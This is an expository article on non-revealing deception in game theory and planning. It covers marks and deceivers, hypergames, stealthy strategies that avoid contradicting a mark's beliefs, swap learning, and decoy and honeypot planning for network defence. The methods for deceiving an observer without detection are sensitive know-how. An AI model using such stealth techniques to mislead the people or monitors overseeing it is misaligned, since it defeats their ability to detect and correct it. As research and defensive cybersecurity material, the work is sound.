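# Non-revealing deception in planning: keeping the mark unaware of being deceived

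## Deception that is noticed and deception that is not

Non-revealing deception is deception that its victim does not notice while it is under way. Game theorists and researchers in automated planning, the part of computer science that works out sequences of actions for reaching a goal, treat it as a requirement on a plan. The *deceiver*, who knows the true situation, must profit from another player's false belief, and that player, the *mark*, must not find out that anyone is deceiving it.

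Some deception needs no such secrecy. A conjuror's audience knows before the first trick that the conjuror means to fool it. The National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991), a survey of research on human performance, calls this sanctioned deception, because the performer and audience have an implicit contract under which a magician who fools nobody has done the job badly. A confidence trickster has no such contract with the victim, and the swindle generally works only while the victim is unaware of it. The conjuror therefore has to hide only how the trick works, while the trickster has to hide both the true state of affairs and the fact that there is a trick. The first psychologists to study deception, in the decades around 1900, took conjuring as their model case, which the National Research Council thinks was probably a poor choice.

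### What the mark may know

A mark can be in any of four states. An *unsuspecting* mark does not think about deception. A *forewarned* mark knows that deception is possible, for example from reading a bank's notice about fraudulent phone calls. A *suspicious* mark thinks that the particular call it has received may be fraudulent. An *informed* mark knows what it was wrong about: the caller does not work for the bank, and the "safe account" belongs to a thief.

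People usually seem not to suspect that they are being deceived. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, defends truth-default theory, which holds that people believe what others tell them until something makes them suspect deception. His favourite example is the research confederate, an assistant who poses as a fellow participant in an experiment. Real participants catch this lie at a rate near zero, well below the roughly 54 percent that is typical when experimenters ask people outright who is lying.

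In a study that Levine published with Steven McCornack in 1990, people who had been warned of possible deception became somewhat less inclined to believe what they heard, but they still leaned towards belief. Suspicion has a stronger effect than a warning. By Levine's account, suspicious people catch more lies but also reject more truths, and the gains and losses roughly cancel.

Researchers disagree about how much suspicion can harm lie detection. Stel, Schwarz and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, induced distrust in their participants, who then rated truth-tellers as *more* deceitful than liars, by 0.89 standard deviations in one study and 2.09 in another. They attribute part of the effect to false beliefs about what liars look like. Levine replies that in the wider literature people tell liars from truth-tellers slightly better than chance, by about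 0.4 standard deviations, and that cues such as blinking or averted eyes carry almost no information. Relying on such cues should reduce accuracy to chance, and it is hard to see how it could push accuracy far below that. Levine has his own theory to defend, but this argument is hard to answer, and his alternative explanation, a small and atypical set of speakers, is at least plausible.

On either reading, suspicion alone is a weak way to detect deception. Levine argues that people do better outside the laboratory because they can compare a statement with facts they already have, and ask what motive the speaker might have and whether the story is plausible. The marks in game models detect deception in roughly this way. They have no nervous behavior to observe, so they compare the moves they see with the moves that their own picture of the situation allows.

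The psychological evidence does not draw a very clear line between marks who have been warned and marks who are suspicious, since Levine treats a warning as one way of producing distrust. The distinction between knowing that deception is going on and knowing the truth is sharper. A conjuror's audience is certain that it is being deceived but has no idea what the truth is.

According to the National Research Council, Daniel and Herbig distinguished in 1982 between deception that increases ambiguity, by confusing the target, and deception that decreases it, by making one wrong alternative look attractive. Suppose an army hears of planned landings on five different beaches. Its commanders may be sure that the enemy planted most of the reports, but they still do not know which beach to defend, so the deception has worked without anyone believing anything false. Now suppose there are only two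 beaches and the enemy has made the northern one look likely. If the commanders find out that the northern landing is a ruse, they also learn that the real one is coming in the south. How much a deceiver loses by being discovered therefore depends on how many possibilities remain open to the mark afterwards.

Fu (2022), in *On Almost-Sure Intention Deception Planning that Exploits Imperfect Observers*, defines the stricter requirement, non-revealing deception, as deception in which the mark is "unaware that deception is being used". The conjuror's trick does not meet this standard, however good it is, and neither does the deception of the enemy with five beaches. Deception of an unsuspecting mark can meet it, and so can deception of a mark that has been forewarned but never connects the general possibility with the case in front of it. The definition does not settle whether a mark with a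 hunch counts as unaware. In formal models this question mostly does not arise, because the mark is given a yes-or-no test of whether its observations fit its picture of the situation.

Gharesifard and Cortés used the terms "deceiver" and "mark" before Fu did, in their 2011 conference paper *Stealthy strategies for deception in hypergames with asymmetric information*. A hypergame is a model in which the players may have different pictures of the game they are in. The paper calls the deceiver's actions "stealthy" when they do not contradict the mark's beliefs. The deceiver remains stealthy until the final move, the "deceiving action", which contradicts those beliefs and makes the mark revise them.

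Both papers call the deceived player the mark, but they differ in what the mark suspects. In the 2011 paper, the mark is unsuspecting. It believes its view of the game is complete and accurate, and assumes that every move the deceiver makes reflects what the deceiver really wants. In Fu's paper, the mark is a defender who monitors a system for intruders. It knows that intruders exist and has a method for detecting them, so it is harder to deceive without its noticing.

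Both models make the generous assumption that the deceiver knows what the mark believes and how it will change its mind after each observation. The National Research Council describes an intelligence scheme, attributed to the CIA officer James Angleton, that requires two people to feed a target false information. An outsider, typically an enemy agent posing as an informant, supplies the falsehoods, and an insider reports how the target is receiving them so that the enemy can fit the next instalment to what the target already believes. The game models assume the deceiver already has the information that the insider would have supplied. Their positive results therefore show what a very well-informed deceiver could do.

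### A game on four states

To define exactly when a deceiver can succeed, we first need an exact definition of winning a game without deception. Planning researchers take this definition from the theory of games on graphs. *Games on Graphs* (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, 2023) gives a textbook-length account of the theory.

The graph consists of *states*, which are the possible situations, and arrows between them. Two players move a token along the arrows. Each state belongs to one of the players, who picks an *action* there, and the action determines which arrow the token follows. A *strategy* gives one player's next move for every possible history of play. Player 1 wants the token to reach a state in a *goal set*, and Player 2 wants to keep it out of that set forever. In the basic version, both players know the whole graph and see every move.

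*Synthesis of Deceptive Strategies in Reachability Games with Action Misperception* (Kulkarni and Fu, 2021) uses an example small enough to solve by hand. The only goal state is s0. In the paper's version, Player 1 has another action that does not affect the result, and the table omits it.

| State | Who moves | Available moves |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | nobody (goal) | the game is over |
| s1 | Player 1 | a1 leads to s0 |
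| s2 | Player 2 | b1 leads to s1; b2 leads to s3 |
| s3 | Player 1 | a1 leads to s2 |

A strategy of Player 1 is *sure winning* from a state if it brings the token to the goal whatever Player 2 does. The *winning region* of Player 1 is the set of states from which such a strategy exists. The standard method for finding this region works backwards from the goal, collecting states from which Player 1 can force the token one step closer. This avoids trying every pair of strategies, which would be infeasible on a large graph.

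Call the set collected so far Z. It begins as the goal set. In each round two kinds of state join it: states of Player 1 in which *at least one* action leads into Z, and states of Player 2 in which *every* action leads into Z. The two conditions differ because Player 1 will pick a helpful action if there is one, while Player 2 will pick an unhelpful one if there is one. In symbols,

Z₀ = F, and Zₖ₊₁ = Zₖ ∪ Pre₁(Zₖ) ∪ Pre₂(Zₖ),

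where F is the goal set and Pre₁ and Pre₂ stand for the two conditions. The computation stops when a round adds nothing.

In the example, Z₀ is {s0}. The first round adds s1, because Player 1 can reach the goal from there by playing a1. In the second round, action b1 leads from s2 into the set, but Player 2 chooses the action at s2 and can play b2, which leads to s3, outside the set. So s2 is not added. State s3 is not added either, because it leads only to s2. The second round adds no states, so the winning region is {s0, s1}.

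Player 2 wins from s2 and s3 by always choosing b2, which keeps the token moving back and forth between those two states forever. The textbook proves that in all such games, every state is winning for one player or the other. On a graph with n states, the computation ends after at most n − 1 rounds, and a careful implementation takes time proportional to the number of arrows. The computation also gives Player 1's winning strategy, which is to move from each state to one that joined the set in an earlier round.

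Player 2's defence depends on b2. Without that action, s2 would join the set in the second round and s3 in the third, and Player 1 would win from every state. With it, Player 2 is safe at s2, provided that it knows why b1 is dangerous. If Player 2 does not know that Player 1 can move from s1 to s0, both actions look harmless and it has no reason to prefer b2. The backward computation assumes that Player 2 knows every arrow on the graph and never takes the wrong one by mistake. The calculation must also include Player 2's mistaken graph when the model adds deception, with Player 1 as the deceiver and Player 2 as the mark.

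### Chance moves and winning with probability one

Suppose now that a fair coin, rather than a player, decides the move at s2, so the token goes to s1 or s3 with probability one half each. A model with a single player and chance moves is a *Markov decision process*. (Bertrand and colleagues count it as a game for one and a half players, with chance as the half.) It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, usually a starting state, and a table of the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that taking action a in state s leads to state s′.

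From s2, a coin toss sends the token to s1 or s3 with equal probability. From s1, Player 1 moves it to the goal, and from s3 it returns to s2 for another toss. The chance that the token has still not gone to s1 after n tosses is (1/2)ⁿ, which is below one in a thousand after ten tosses and approaches zero as n grows. Player 1 is not sure to win from s2, because the token could keep going to s3 forever, but the probability of this is zero. A strategy that reaches the goal with probability one is *almost-sure winning*, and the almost-sure winning region here contains all four states.

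In the original game, where both players know the graph, the distinction makes no difference because, as Kulkarni and Fu note, the sure and almost-sure regions of such games coincide. An opponent who understands the danger always picks b2 instead of choosing at random. Chance, or an opponent who behaves like chance, makes the two regions differ.

The backward computation must be changed to handle this case. If it treats the coin as an opponent, it wrongly leaves out s2. But if it includes every state from which the goal is possible, it can include too many. Suppose we change the example again so that s3 is a dead end from which the token cannot return. The goal is still possible from s2, but only with probability one half.

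Fu gives an algorithm that avoids both errors by keeping two sets. The outer set Y holds the remaining candidate states. The inner set X starts from the goal and grows backwards within Y. A state in Y joins X if some action leads from it into X with positive probability and never leads out of Y. When X stops growing, it becomes the new Y, and the algorithm rebuilds X from the goal. The algorithm ends when Y no longer shrinks.

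With the dead end in place, the run goes as follows:

| Pass | Y at the start | States that join X, in order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s0, s1, s2, s3 | s0, s1, s2 | s3 drops out |
| 2 | s0, s1, s2 | s0, s1 | s2 drops out, since the coin may send the token to s3 |
| 3 | s0, s1 | s0, s1 | no change, so the procedure stops |

The almost-sure winning region is {s0, s1}. If s3 leads back to s2, as it did at first, all four states join X on the first pass and the procedure stops there.

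The same algorithm also works when the player must reach the goal set F without ever entering a set U of *unsafe* states, which Fu calls a reach-avoid objective. The only change is that the outer set Y starts without the states in U, so no action that could end in an unsafe state can count as a winning move.

This procedure depends only on whether each probability is zero or positive. If the fair coin is replaced by one that sends the token to s3 ninety-nine times in a hundred, and s3 leads back to s2, Player 1 still wins almost surely. But after ten tosses, the chance that the token has not yet gone to s1 is about 90 percent. As Fu points out, almost-sure winning does not guarantee how long the play will take. A planner who cares about time can look for the quickest strategy among those that win almost surely.

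To model non-revealing deception, Fu expands each state to include what the mark believes about it. A combined state is classed as unsafe if the mark has seen something that no honest player would have done. The algorithm from the four-state example can then determine whether a deceiver can reach its goal unnoticed with probability one, by computing the almost-sure winning region of this larger process. However, the number of possible beliefs, and so the size of the process, can grow exponentially with the number of original states.

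## The mark's picture of the game and what contradicts it

Whether a move looks like something an honest player would do depends on what the mark thinks the game is. Ordinary game theory usually assumes that all players see the same game. Peter Bennett dropped that assumption in 1977, and Kovach, Gibson and Lamont (2015), in *Hypergame Theory*, credit him with coining the word *hypergame*. In a hypergame, each player has a *perceptual game*, the game it believes it is playing. A player can be wrong about who else is playing, what the others can do, or which outcomes they prefer.

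The early work used hypergames to explain past decisions. *Aristotle's fallacy* (Giesen and Bennett, 1979) analysed a case from the oil shipping business in which decisions that looked "stupid" in a conventional game model turned out to be rational given what the players knew and believed. Players can be mistaken without anyone deceiving them. Deception occurs when one player knows about another's mistake and plans around it, and the levels of a hypergame represent who knows what.

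### Levels of misperception

Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *A Survey on Hypergame Theory*, use a version of rock-paper-scissors in which one player does not know that scissors exist. The example works at each of the first three levels:

- At level 0, both players know all three moves and play the true game.
- At level 1, one player thinks that rock and paper are the only moves. The other knows about scissors and takes it for granted that its opponent does too.
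- At level 2, the better-informed player also knows that its opponent has never heard of scissors. The opponent still suspects nothing.

If rock and paper are the only moves, paper cannot lose, so the uninformed player plays paper. Its opponent has no reason to expect this at level 1, but does at level 2, and so plays scissors and wins. The trick works only once, because the mark has now seen a move missing from its picture of the game. Bennett calls unexpected outcomes of this kind *strategic surprise*.

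*Deceptive Labeling* (Kulkarni, Luo and colleagues, 2020) writes the levels in terms of two games. G₁ is the true game, which the deceiver sees, and G₂ is the game the mark sees. The level-1 hypergame is the pair (G₁, G₂). The level-2 hypergame is ((G₁, G₂), G₂), in which the deceiver sees both games and the mark sees only G₂.

The mark's side of this is more extreme than it may look. In the simplest kind of hypergame, according to Sasaki and Kijima (2012), in *Hypergames and Bayesian Games*, each player believes that its own game is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A mark in a level-2 hypergame still believes this. It has not considered the true game and judged it unlikely; it has not considered it at all. (A Bayesian game, in which players put probabilities on what they are unsure of, can describe the same situation, but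 the mark then gives its own picture a probability of one.)

At level 3, player A has a view about what player B thinks player C, or A, believes. Trencsenyi and colleagues stop at this level, partly because people seldom reason more than three levels deep. A deceiver facing an unsuspecting mark needs only level 2.

### Which moves make sense to the mark

A perceptual game specifies what the players can do and what they want. To know which moves would surprise the mark, we also need to know what it expects players to do in that game. Kulkarni and colleagues use *subjective rationalizability*, which *Subjective Rationalizability in Hypergames* (Sasaki, 2014) defined for games played once.

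An action is subjectively rationalizable for a player if it is a best reply, in that player's own game, to something the player can expect the opponent to do. The expected action must itself be a best reply in the game that the player attributes to the opponent, and so on without end. If the player believes that its game is common knowledge, every step in this chain refers to the same game. The analyst can then find the rationalizable actions by deleting every action that is never a best reply to the opponent's remaining actions, and repeating until there are none left to delete.

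Kulkarni and colleagues assume that both players reason this way and that each knows the other does. The mark therefore becomes aware of its misperception when the deceiver takes an action that is not subjectively rationalizable in the mark's perceptual game, meaning one that doesn't make sense in the game the mark thinks it is playing.

One of Sasaki's small games illustrates the rule. The deceiver chooses the row and the mark chooses the column. Each cell lists the deceiver's payoff first and the mark's second, both as the mark sees them.

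| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| a | 3, 2 | 2, 3 |
| b | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |

The mark does better by playing y whatever the deceiver does. It assumes the deceiver can work this out and will play b, the best reply to y. So b raises no suspicion, while a would look irrational. In Sasaki's example, the deceiver is the row player and also has an action c that the mark doesn't know about. Playing c would contradict the mark's picture of the game even more plainly than a, because the mark would have to add a new row to make sense of it.

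Now give the mark a different picture, also from Sasaki's paper:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |
| b | 2, 3 | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| c | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

For the deceiver, a is the best reply to x, b to y, and c to z. For the mark, y is the best reply to a, x to b, and z to c. Every action is a best reply to an action that is itself a best reply, so none is eliminated and the deceiver can play a, b or c without breaking the rule. A mark that expected a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's action is a best reply to the other's actual choice, would be much harder to fool. The only such equilibrium without randomizing is c with z, so a or b would surprise that mark.

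Sasaki concedes that rationalizability often gives no prediction of what players will do. This is a drawback for predicting behavior, but it gives a deceiver more freedom. A proof that a deception is stealthy therefore depends partly on how loose the mark's expectations are, and rationalizability makes them about as loose as they can be for a mark that still believes its opponent is rational.

Kulkarni and colleagues prove that, in games on graphs without chance moves, the rule reduces to two cases. If the mark thinks the deceiver is in a winning position, the deceiver must choose a move that keeps it in one, since a rational player would not give up a win. If the mark thinks the deceiver is losing, every available move satisfies the rule, because they all lose equally.

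Suppose the mark's picture of the same four-state graph lacks only the arrow from s1 to the goal, s0. In that picture, Player 1 cannot reach the goal from s1, s2 or s3. Under this rule, the mark stops checking Player 1's moves once it believes Player 1 has lost, so nothing Player 1 does at s3 can look strange. The first move to contradict the picture is the one from s1 to s0, which wins the game.

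Kulkarni and colleagues also require stealth only until the deceiver reaches a state from which it can win the true game whatever the mark does. In the four-state graph that state is s1, where discovering everything would no longer help the mark.

### False beliefs that survive repeated play

When players meet repeatedly, a false belief lasts only if it survives every round. Sasaki and Kijima, in *Preservation of Misperceptions*, studied when this can happen without anyone trying to deceive. In one of their examples, a boy and a girl choose separately between a boxing match and a concert. He prefers boxing and she prefers music, but both care most about being together. He wrongly believes that she has no interest in boxing, and she wrongly believes that he has no interest in music. So he goes to the concert and she goes to the boxing match, each expecting to find the other there. Both are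 surprised and have a reason to find out what they got wrong.

In another example, the mistake can last. Two players each rank four outcomes and have the same favourite, but each is wrong about the other's ranking. They can settle on an outcome that is only the third choice of each. This outcome is an equilibrium in the game as each player pictures it, so each sees the other do what it expected. The misperception leaves both worse off in every round, and nothing in the play gives them a reason to correct it.

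Sasaki and Kijima call an outcome a *stable hyper Nash equilibrium* if it is a Nash equilibrium in every player's perceptual game. They prove that when players misperceive only each other's preferences, any such outcome is also a Nash equilibrium of the true game. Lasting mistakes about preferences can therefore affect which equilibrium the players reach, but can't keep them at an outcome that isn't an equilibrium of the true game.

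The proof of this apparently strong limit on how much a deceiver could gain from a belief that never meets a contradiction relies on every player acting on its own picture of the game. A level-2 deceiver need not do that. It could keep choosing an action that the mark wrongly believes is its best reply, because it gains more from the mark's response than it loses by not playing its true best reply. The outcome would then be an equilibrium in the mark's picture but not in the true game. The deceiver would have to give up a better reply in every round, since taking that reply even once would show the mark what it really wants.

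### Teaching the mark a false preference

The deceptions so far exploit a mistaken belief that the mark already holds. Gharesifard and Cortés asked how a deceiver could create a new one. They presented their method in their 2011 conference paper and again in a journal version, *Stealthy Deception in Hypergames Under Informational Asymmetry* (2014). The deceiver makes a particular move look unprofitable so that the mark will give it up.

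An outcome is a pair of actions, one for each player. The players take turns, and on its turn a player can change its own action, which moves play to a different outcome. The mark ranks all the outcomes and has a belief about how the deceiver ranks them. The deceiver knows the mark's ranking and this belief. When the mark has several attractive moves, the deceiver does not know which one the mark will choose, so it assigns a probability to each.

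Gharesifard and Cortés use the two rankings to build a graph of the moves that the mark considers sensible. An arrow leads from one outcome to another if a player can get there by changing its own action, prefers the new outcome, and the opponent cannot respond with a *sanction*. A sanction is a reply that benefits the opponent and leaves the first player worse off than before it moved. The graph contains the moves the mark would make and those it expects from the deceiver. The mark expects play to stop at any outcome that no arrow leads out of.

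Suppose the mark believes that the deceiver ranks four outcomes in the order K, L, M, N, from best to worst, and then sees the deceiver move from L to N. Since a rational player would not move to an outcome it likes less, the mark concludes that the deceiver prefers N to L and swaps the two, making the order K, N, M, L. This method, called *swap learning*, is crude because the mark now also believes that the deceiver prefers M to L, although it has no evidence about M.

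An earlier paper by the same two researchers, *Evolution of the perception about the opponent in hypergames* (2010), showed that swap learning reduces the mismatch between the mark's belief and the opponent's real ranking. It also showed that swap learning could leave the mark with an inconsistent view of which outcomes are stable, and it introduced a modified version to fix this. The mismatch is guaranteed to shrink only if the opponent is rational. A deceiver can deliberately break that condition by moving from L to N only to make the mark think that the deceiver likes N.

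Say that the deceiver wants to stop the mark from moving from outcome x to outcome y. It cannot change how much the mark likes y, but it can make the mark expect a sanction there. It needs two further outcomes, both of which use the same action of the mark as y does, so that the deceiver can move among the three:

- a *threat* u, which the mark likes less than x;
- a *launching point* w, which the mark believes the deceiver likes at least as much as y. (It can be y itself.)

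The deceiver moves from w to u. In response, the mark swaps w and u in its belief about the deceiver's ranking, which places u above y. The mark now believes that if it moved from x to y, the deceiver would move to u, leaving the mark worse off than if it had stayed at x. Its graph therefore no longer includes the move from x to y.

If the deceiver doesn't start at a launching point, getting there takes moves that the mark will see. A sequence of outcomes is *stealthy* if every move except the last, the deceiving action, follows an arrow in the mark's graph, so that the graph stays the same until that last move.

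The deceiving action cannot follow an arrow. If the mark had already believed that the deceiver preferred u to y, it would have expected the sanction, and there would have been no arrow from x to y to remove. So before the deception the mark must believe that the deceiver ranks u below y, and therefore below w, which means a move from w to u will surprise it.

Gharesifard and Cortés prove that a stealthy sequence can remove the arrow exactly when two conditions hold. First, there must be at least one threat. Second, play must be able to follow arrows in the mark's graph from the starting outcome to a launching point where the deceiver moves next, with the mark making only moves that the deceiver thinks have some chance of happening. The second condition holds automatically if play is already at a launching point.

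The results are incomplete for a deceiver that is willing to surprise the mark earlier. A threat is still necessary, and a threat together with a launching point is enough if play has already reached that point, but there is a gap between these two conditions. Each surprising move changes the mark's graph, so the number of possibilities to examine grows quickly with the length of the plan. Requiring stealth leaves the deceiver fewer moves, but it keeps the graph fixed, which makes the planning problem much easier to solve.

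### An example with fifty outcomes

Gharesifard and Cortés illustrate the method with a game in which the mark has five actions and the deceiver has ten, which gives fifty outcomes. The outcomes are numbered in blocks of five. The deceiver's action determines the block, and the mark's action determines the position within it. The mark can therefore change the outcome only within a block, while the deceiver always changes the outcome's number by a multiple of five.

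The deceiver wants to remove the arrow from 29 to 26, a move that the mark would make if play came to 29. The possible threats are 11, 31 and 41, and the possible launching points are 1, 6, 26 and 36. Play starts at 14. From there the deceiver has three moves that the mark would find sensible, to 9, 24 or 39, and it chooses 24. If all goes as it hopes, play continues like this:

| Who moves | From | To | Arrow in the mark's graph? |
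|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiver | 14 | 24 | yes |
| Mark | 24 | 25 | yes |
| Deceiver | 25 | 40 | yes |
| Mark | 40 | 36 | yes |
| Deceiver | 36 | 11 | no |

After the last move, the mark swaps 36 and 11 in its belief about the deceiver's ranking. It now thinks that if it moved from 29 to 26, the deceiver would respond by moving to 11, which the mark likes less than 29. So it no longer wants to move to 26.

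The deceiver puts the probability of reaching 36 along this path at 0.52. The uncertainty comes from the mark's two moves. The deceiver weights each arrow the mark could follow by fifty minus the mark's ranking of its destination, then divides by the total weight of the available arrows to get a probability. If the mark had a choice between its 10th and its 30th favourite outcome, the weights would be 40 and 20, and the probabilities two thirds and one third. Gharesifard and Cortés stress that their results do not depend on this particular formula.

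The figure of 0.52 is not the chance that the deception will eventually succeed, because if the mark leaves the path, the deceiver plans a new one from the current position. It is also not the chance of going unnoticed. The mark finds every move before the last sensible, on this path or any replacement, and the last move is certain to surprise the mark.

The chance that the deceiver gains anything can't be worked out from the example, which includes the mark's ranking and the mark's belief about the deceiver's ranking, but not the deceiver's real preferences. When the deception is complete, play is at outcome 11, but the move the mark has given up starts at outcome 29. The false belief matters only if play reaches 29, and the mark will be choosing its moves from a new graph. Gharesifard and Cortés describe removing an arrow as a stepping stone towards making the mark stay at an outcome it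 would otherwise leave.

### How the mark explains a surprise

The move from 36 to 11 is an exposure in the strict sense, since what the mark sees no longer fits its picture. But the mark concludes that it was wrong about what the deceiver likes, not that anyone is deceiving it. It corrects its belief and is now wrong in a new way. This mark might still count as unaware on Fu's definition, but under the rule Kulkarni and colleagues use, it has become aware of a misperception. The formal models test for contradictions because these are easy to define, and a deceiver that never causes one is certainly safe. One that does may also be safe, depending on how the mark explains the contradiction.

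Swap learning allows only one explanation, which is that the mark had the opponent's preferences wrong. A real mark could also think that the opponent might have made a careless mistake, or might be acting sensibly on a mistaken picture of the game. Giesen and Bennett found the latter behind the "stupid" decisions in the oil shipping business. A mark that believes its own game is common knowledge cannot consider that possibility, because it assumes every player sees the same game. It cannot consider deception either, for much the same reason.

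Dropping the assumption of rationality does not obviously favour either side, because a mark that allows for careless mistakes would be harder to deceive in some ways and easier in others. It might put the move from 36 to 11 down to a slip, keep its old beliefs, and go from 29 to 26 as soon as it could, in which case the deception would fail. But in the first of Sasaki's tables, the same tolerance would help a deceiver that wanted to play a once without giving itself away. A mark that expects nothing of its opponent will never notice a contradiction, so it will not draw false conclusions from one.

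Swap learning can also miss a surprise. Suppose the mark believes that the deceiver would like to move from one outcome to another but won't dare to, because the mark could punish it. There is then no arrow for that move. If the deceiver makes it anyway, the mark is surprised, but its belief about the deceiver's preferences was right, so there is nothing to swap. The mark could reasonably ask why the deceiver was not afraid, but swap learning gives it no way to record that question.

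In both models, the mark sees every move. If it missed some, it would have fewer chances to notice a contradiction, but the deceiving action would also have no effect unless the mark saw it.

In both models, the mark does not check whether its results are as good as it expected. *Adaptation Procedure in misinformation games* (2025) describes players who revise their picture of the game when their payoffs differ from those they expected, even if nobody has made a strange move. To fool such a mark, a deceiver would have to choose moves that look sensible and also keep the mark from noticing its losses until it is too late.

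## Planning with hidden decoys

A honeypot is a computer that looks like a useful part of a network but exists only to catch intruders. Suppose an intruder (the mark) is looking for the customer database on a network where the defender (the deceiver) has set up a honeypot. Both see the same machines and connections, but only the defender knows that one of the machines is a honeypot. The defender wants the intruder to enter the honeypot before reaching the database, and wants nothing to happen on the way that would make the intruder doubt its beliefs about the network.

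*Deceptive Labeling*, by Kulkarni and colleagues, expresses this second goal as a rule for deleting moves from a graph, so that a planning algorithm can use it. Standard algorithms for games on graphs can then plan with the moves that remain.

### Tracking two games at once

Each state in this model has labels, such as "decoy" or "database". The players agree about the states, the moves and the deceiver's objective, but the mark has a false belief about at least one label.

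The objective is a logical formula over the labels. It can be a single goal, such as "eventually reach the database", or a sequence, such as breaking into machine 2 and later into machine 3. A small automaton tracks progress toward the objective. Players who read the labels differently can end up with different automaton states after the same moves. The planner therefore tracks a triple (s, q, p), where s is the current state of the graph, q is the automaton state under the true labels, and p is the automaton state under the mark's reading of the labels. Every move updates all three. If the graph has n states and the automaton has m, there are at most n × m² triples.

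*A Theory of Hypergames on Graphs for Synthesizing Dynamic Cyber Defense* (Kulkarni and Fu, 2020) gives an example in which an intruder has just broken into a machine that is secretly a decoy. The defender's objective is now complete on the true checklist, but nothing has changed yet on the intruder's.

The planner next solves the game as the mark sees it, to find out who the mark thinks is winning at each point. It then deletes any move, by either player, that the mark would see as giving up a win, since a rational player never does so. Deleting the mark's moves helps the deceiver, which no longer has to prepare for replies that the mark would regard as blunders. Deleting the deceiver's own moves limits its options but keeps the mark from noticing the deception.

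A strategy is *stealthy deceptive winning* if it brings play to a state from which the deceiver can win the true game openly, whatever the mark does, as long as the mark does what it considers rational. Until then, the strategy must use only moves that make sense in the mark's perceptual game. Kulkarni and colleagues prove that the deceiver has a sure-winning strategy of this kind exactly when it has an ordinary sure-winning strategy in the trimmed game. The backward computation from the four-state graph finds this strategy, with the truly winning states as the goal set.

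This result assumes the worst case, in which the mark always happens to choose the most damaging of its rational moves. The mark can't do this deliberately because it doesn't know q, the true checklist, and all its rational moves look equally good to it. So Kulkarni and colleagues also consider a mark that chooses among them at random, giving each some positive probability. The mark's states then become chance states, and the game becomes a Markov decision process with the deceiver as its only player. Their second theorem is that the deceiver has a stealthy strategy that wins with probability one exactly when it has an almost-sure winning strategy in this process. As with the coin in the four-state game, the exact probabilities don't matter.

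### An example with eight states

Kulkarni and colleagues illustrate both theorems on a graph with states numbered 0 to 7. The deceiver needs to reach state 5. The mark is trying to stop it, but thinks that the deceiver's goal is state 2. The following moves decide the outcome:

| State | Who moves | Moves | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mark | to 0 or to 4 | neither |
| 3 | Deceiver | to 2 or to 4 | 3 to 4 |
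| 4 | Mark | to 3 or to 5 | 4 to 3 |

If the mark knew the truth, the deceiver could force a win only from states 5, 6 and 7. At state 4 the mark would go to 3, and it could do so every time the deceiver came back.

The mark believes that the deceiver wins from states 2 and 3. It therefore avoids moving from 4 to 3 and goes to 5 instead, which is the deceiver's real goal. With the move from 4 to 3 deleted, state 4 joins the winning region, which becomes {4, 5, 6, 7}. In the triple notation, play goes from (4, 0, 0) to (5, 1, 0). The second entry changes to 1 because the objective is complete, while the third, which is the mark's own record, stays at 0.

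State 3 does not join, although it is next to state 4. From 3 the deceiver could move straight to 2, which the mark believes to be the goal, so a move to 4 would make no sense to the mark. The stealth requirement therefore rules that move out. Without the requirement the deceiver could still try it, but the mark would then know that something was wrong with its picture of the game, and the model does not predict what the mark would do at state 4.

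States 0 and 1 show the difference between sure and almost-sure winning. From state 1, the mark can move to 4, from which it will walk into the deceiver's goal, or to 0, from which play can return to 1. Both moves look safe to the mark. If it always chooses 0, play can loop forever, so the deceiver is not sure to win. If it chooses at random, it will eventually move to 4. The algorithm for the almost-sure region adds state 4 first, then 1, then 0. Kulkarni and colleagues report that the region includes all states of the game, meaning those that play can still reach after the deletions (0, 1, 4, 5, 6 and 7). The mark never lets play into 2 or 3.

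The value of this second result depends on whether a real mark would behave like that. The mark wants to keep the deceiver away from state 2, and going back and forth between 1 and 0 forever does this. A mark with a fixed habit of choosing 0 would be just as rational and would never lose. Kulkarni and colleagues reply that if the mark never chose some move, the modeller should have left that move out of the game. This is fair as a matter of definition, but it means the deceiver has to know the mark's habits as well as its beliefs.

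### An intruder on a network

Kulkarni and Fu apply the same method to a network of six hosts. Each host runs some of three services, and each service has a vulnerability that lets an intruder into the host, in some cases with full control. The intruder starts at host 0 with an ordinary user's access. It wants to compromise hosts 2 and 5 without entering a decoy first, and doesn't know that host 4 is one. All the defender can do is suspend services that nobody urgently needs, and only host 3 has any.

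If the intruder knew about the decoy, the defender could protect the network starting from any of 131 game states. When the intruder doesn't know, the number rises to 193. These include the game's initial state, where the intruder believes it can win. The two cases differ only in what the intruder knows, so all 62 additional states are due to its false belief.

In a smaller example from the same chapter, the outcome depends on how the intruder chooses between two moves. The intruder is at node 1 and wants to reach node 3. It can go there directly or go to node 2, a hidden decoy that looks like another way to node 3. An intruder that knew about the decoy would go straight to node 3. One that doesn't know believes both moves are certain to succeed, so it has no strict reason to prefer either. The defender wins if the intruder goes to node 2, so Kulkarni and Fu credit the defender only with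 some positive probability of winning. The rule about rational moves doesn't require the intruder to take the direct route, though most people would probably expect it to.

### Traps and fake targets

The decoys so far work as traps, because the intruder takes them for ordinary machines. A defender can also make an ordinary machine look like a prize. Kulkarni, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Integrated Resource Allocation and Strategy Synthesis in Safety Games on Graphs*, compare the two:

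- A *trap* looks like an ordinary state. For example, a defender can repair a security hole but make it look as if the hole were still open.
- A *fake target* looks like one of the states the intruder wants to reach. A honeypot that imitates a data server is one.

An intruder that enters either kind of decoy, a trap or a fake target, cannot leave. A trap does not change what the intruder believes about the game, while a fake target makes it believe there is an additional goal.

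The analysis covers the states from which the intruder could force its way to a real target if there were no decoys. The defender may put decoys only on these states, and Kulkarni and colleagues prove that this never changes who the intruder thinks is winning. The intruder therefore thinks the defender has already lost, so none of the defender's moves can look strange to it. The defender gives up nothing to go unnoticed, whereas the deceiver in the eight-state game had to give up a state.

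In the model, the game ends when the intruder enters a decoy and discovers the deception. In practice, the defender may also care about later games. *When to Deceive* (2025), which models how a defender should time its deceptions, assumes that a technique becomes unusable once an attacker has recognised it. Under that assumption, the defender has a reason to keep a decoy secret even from an intruder it has already stopped.

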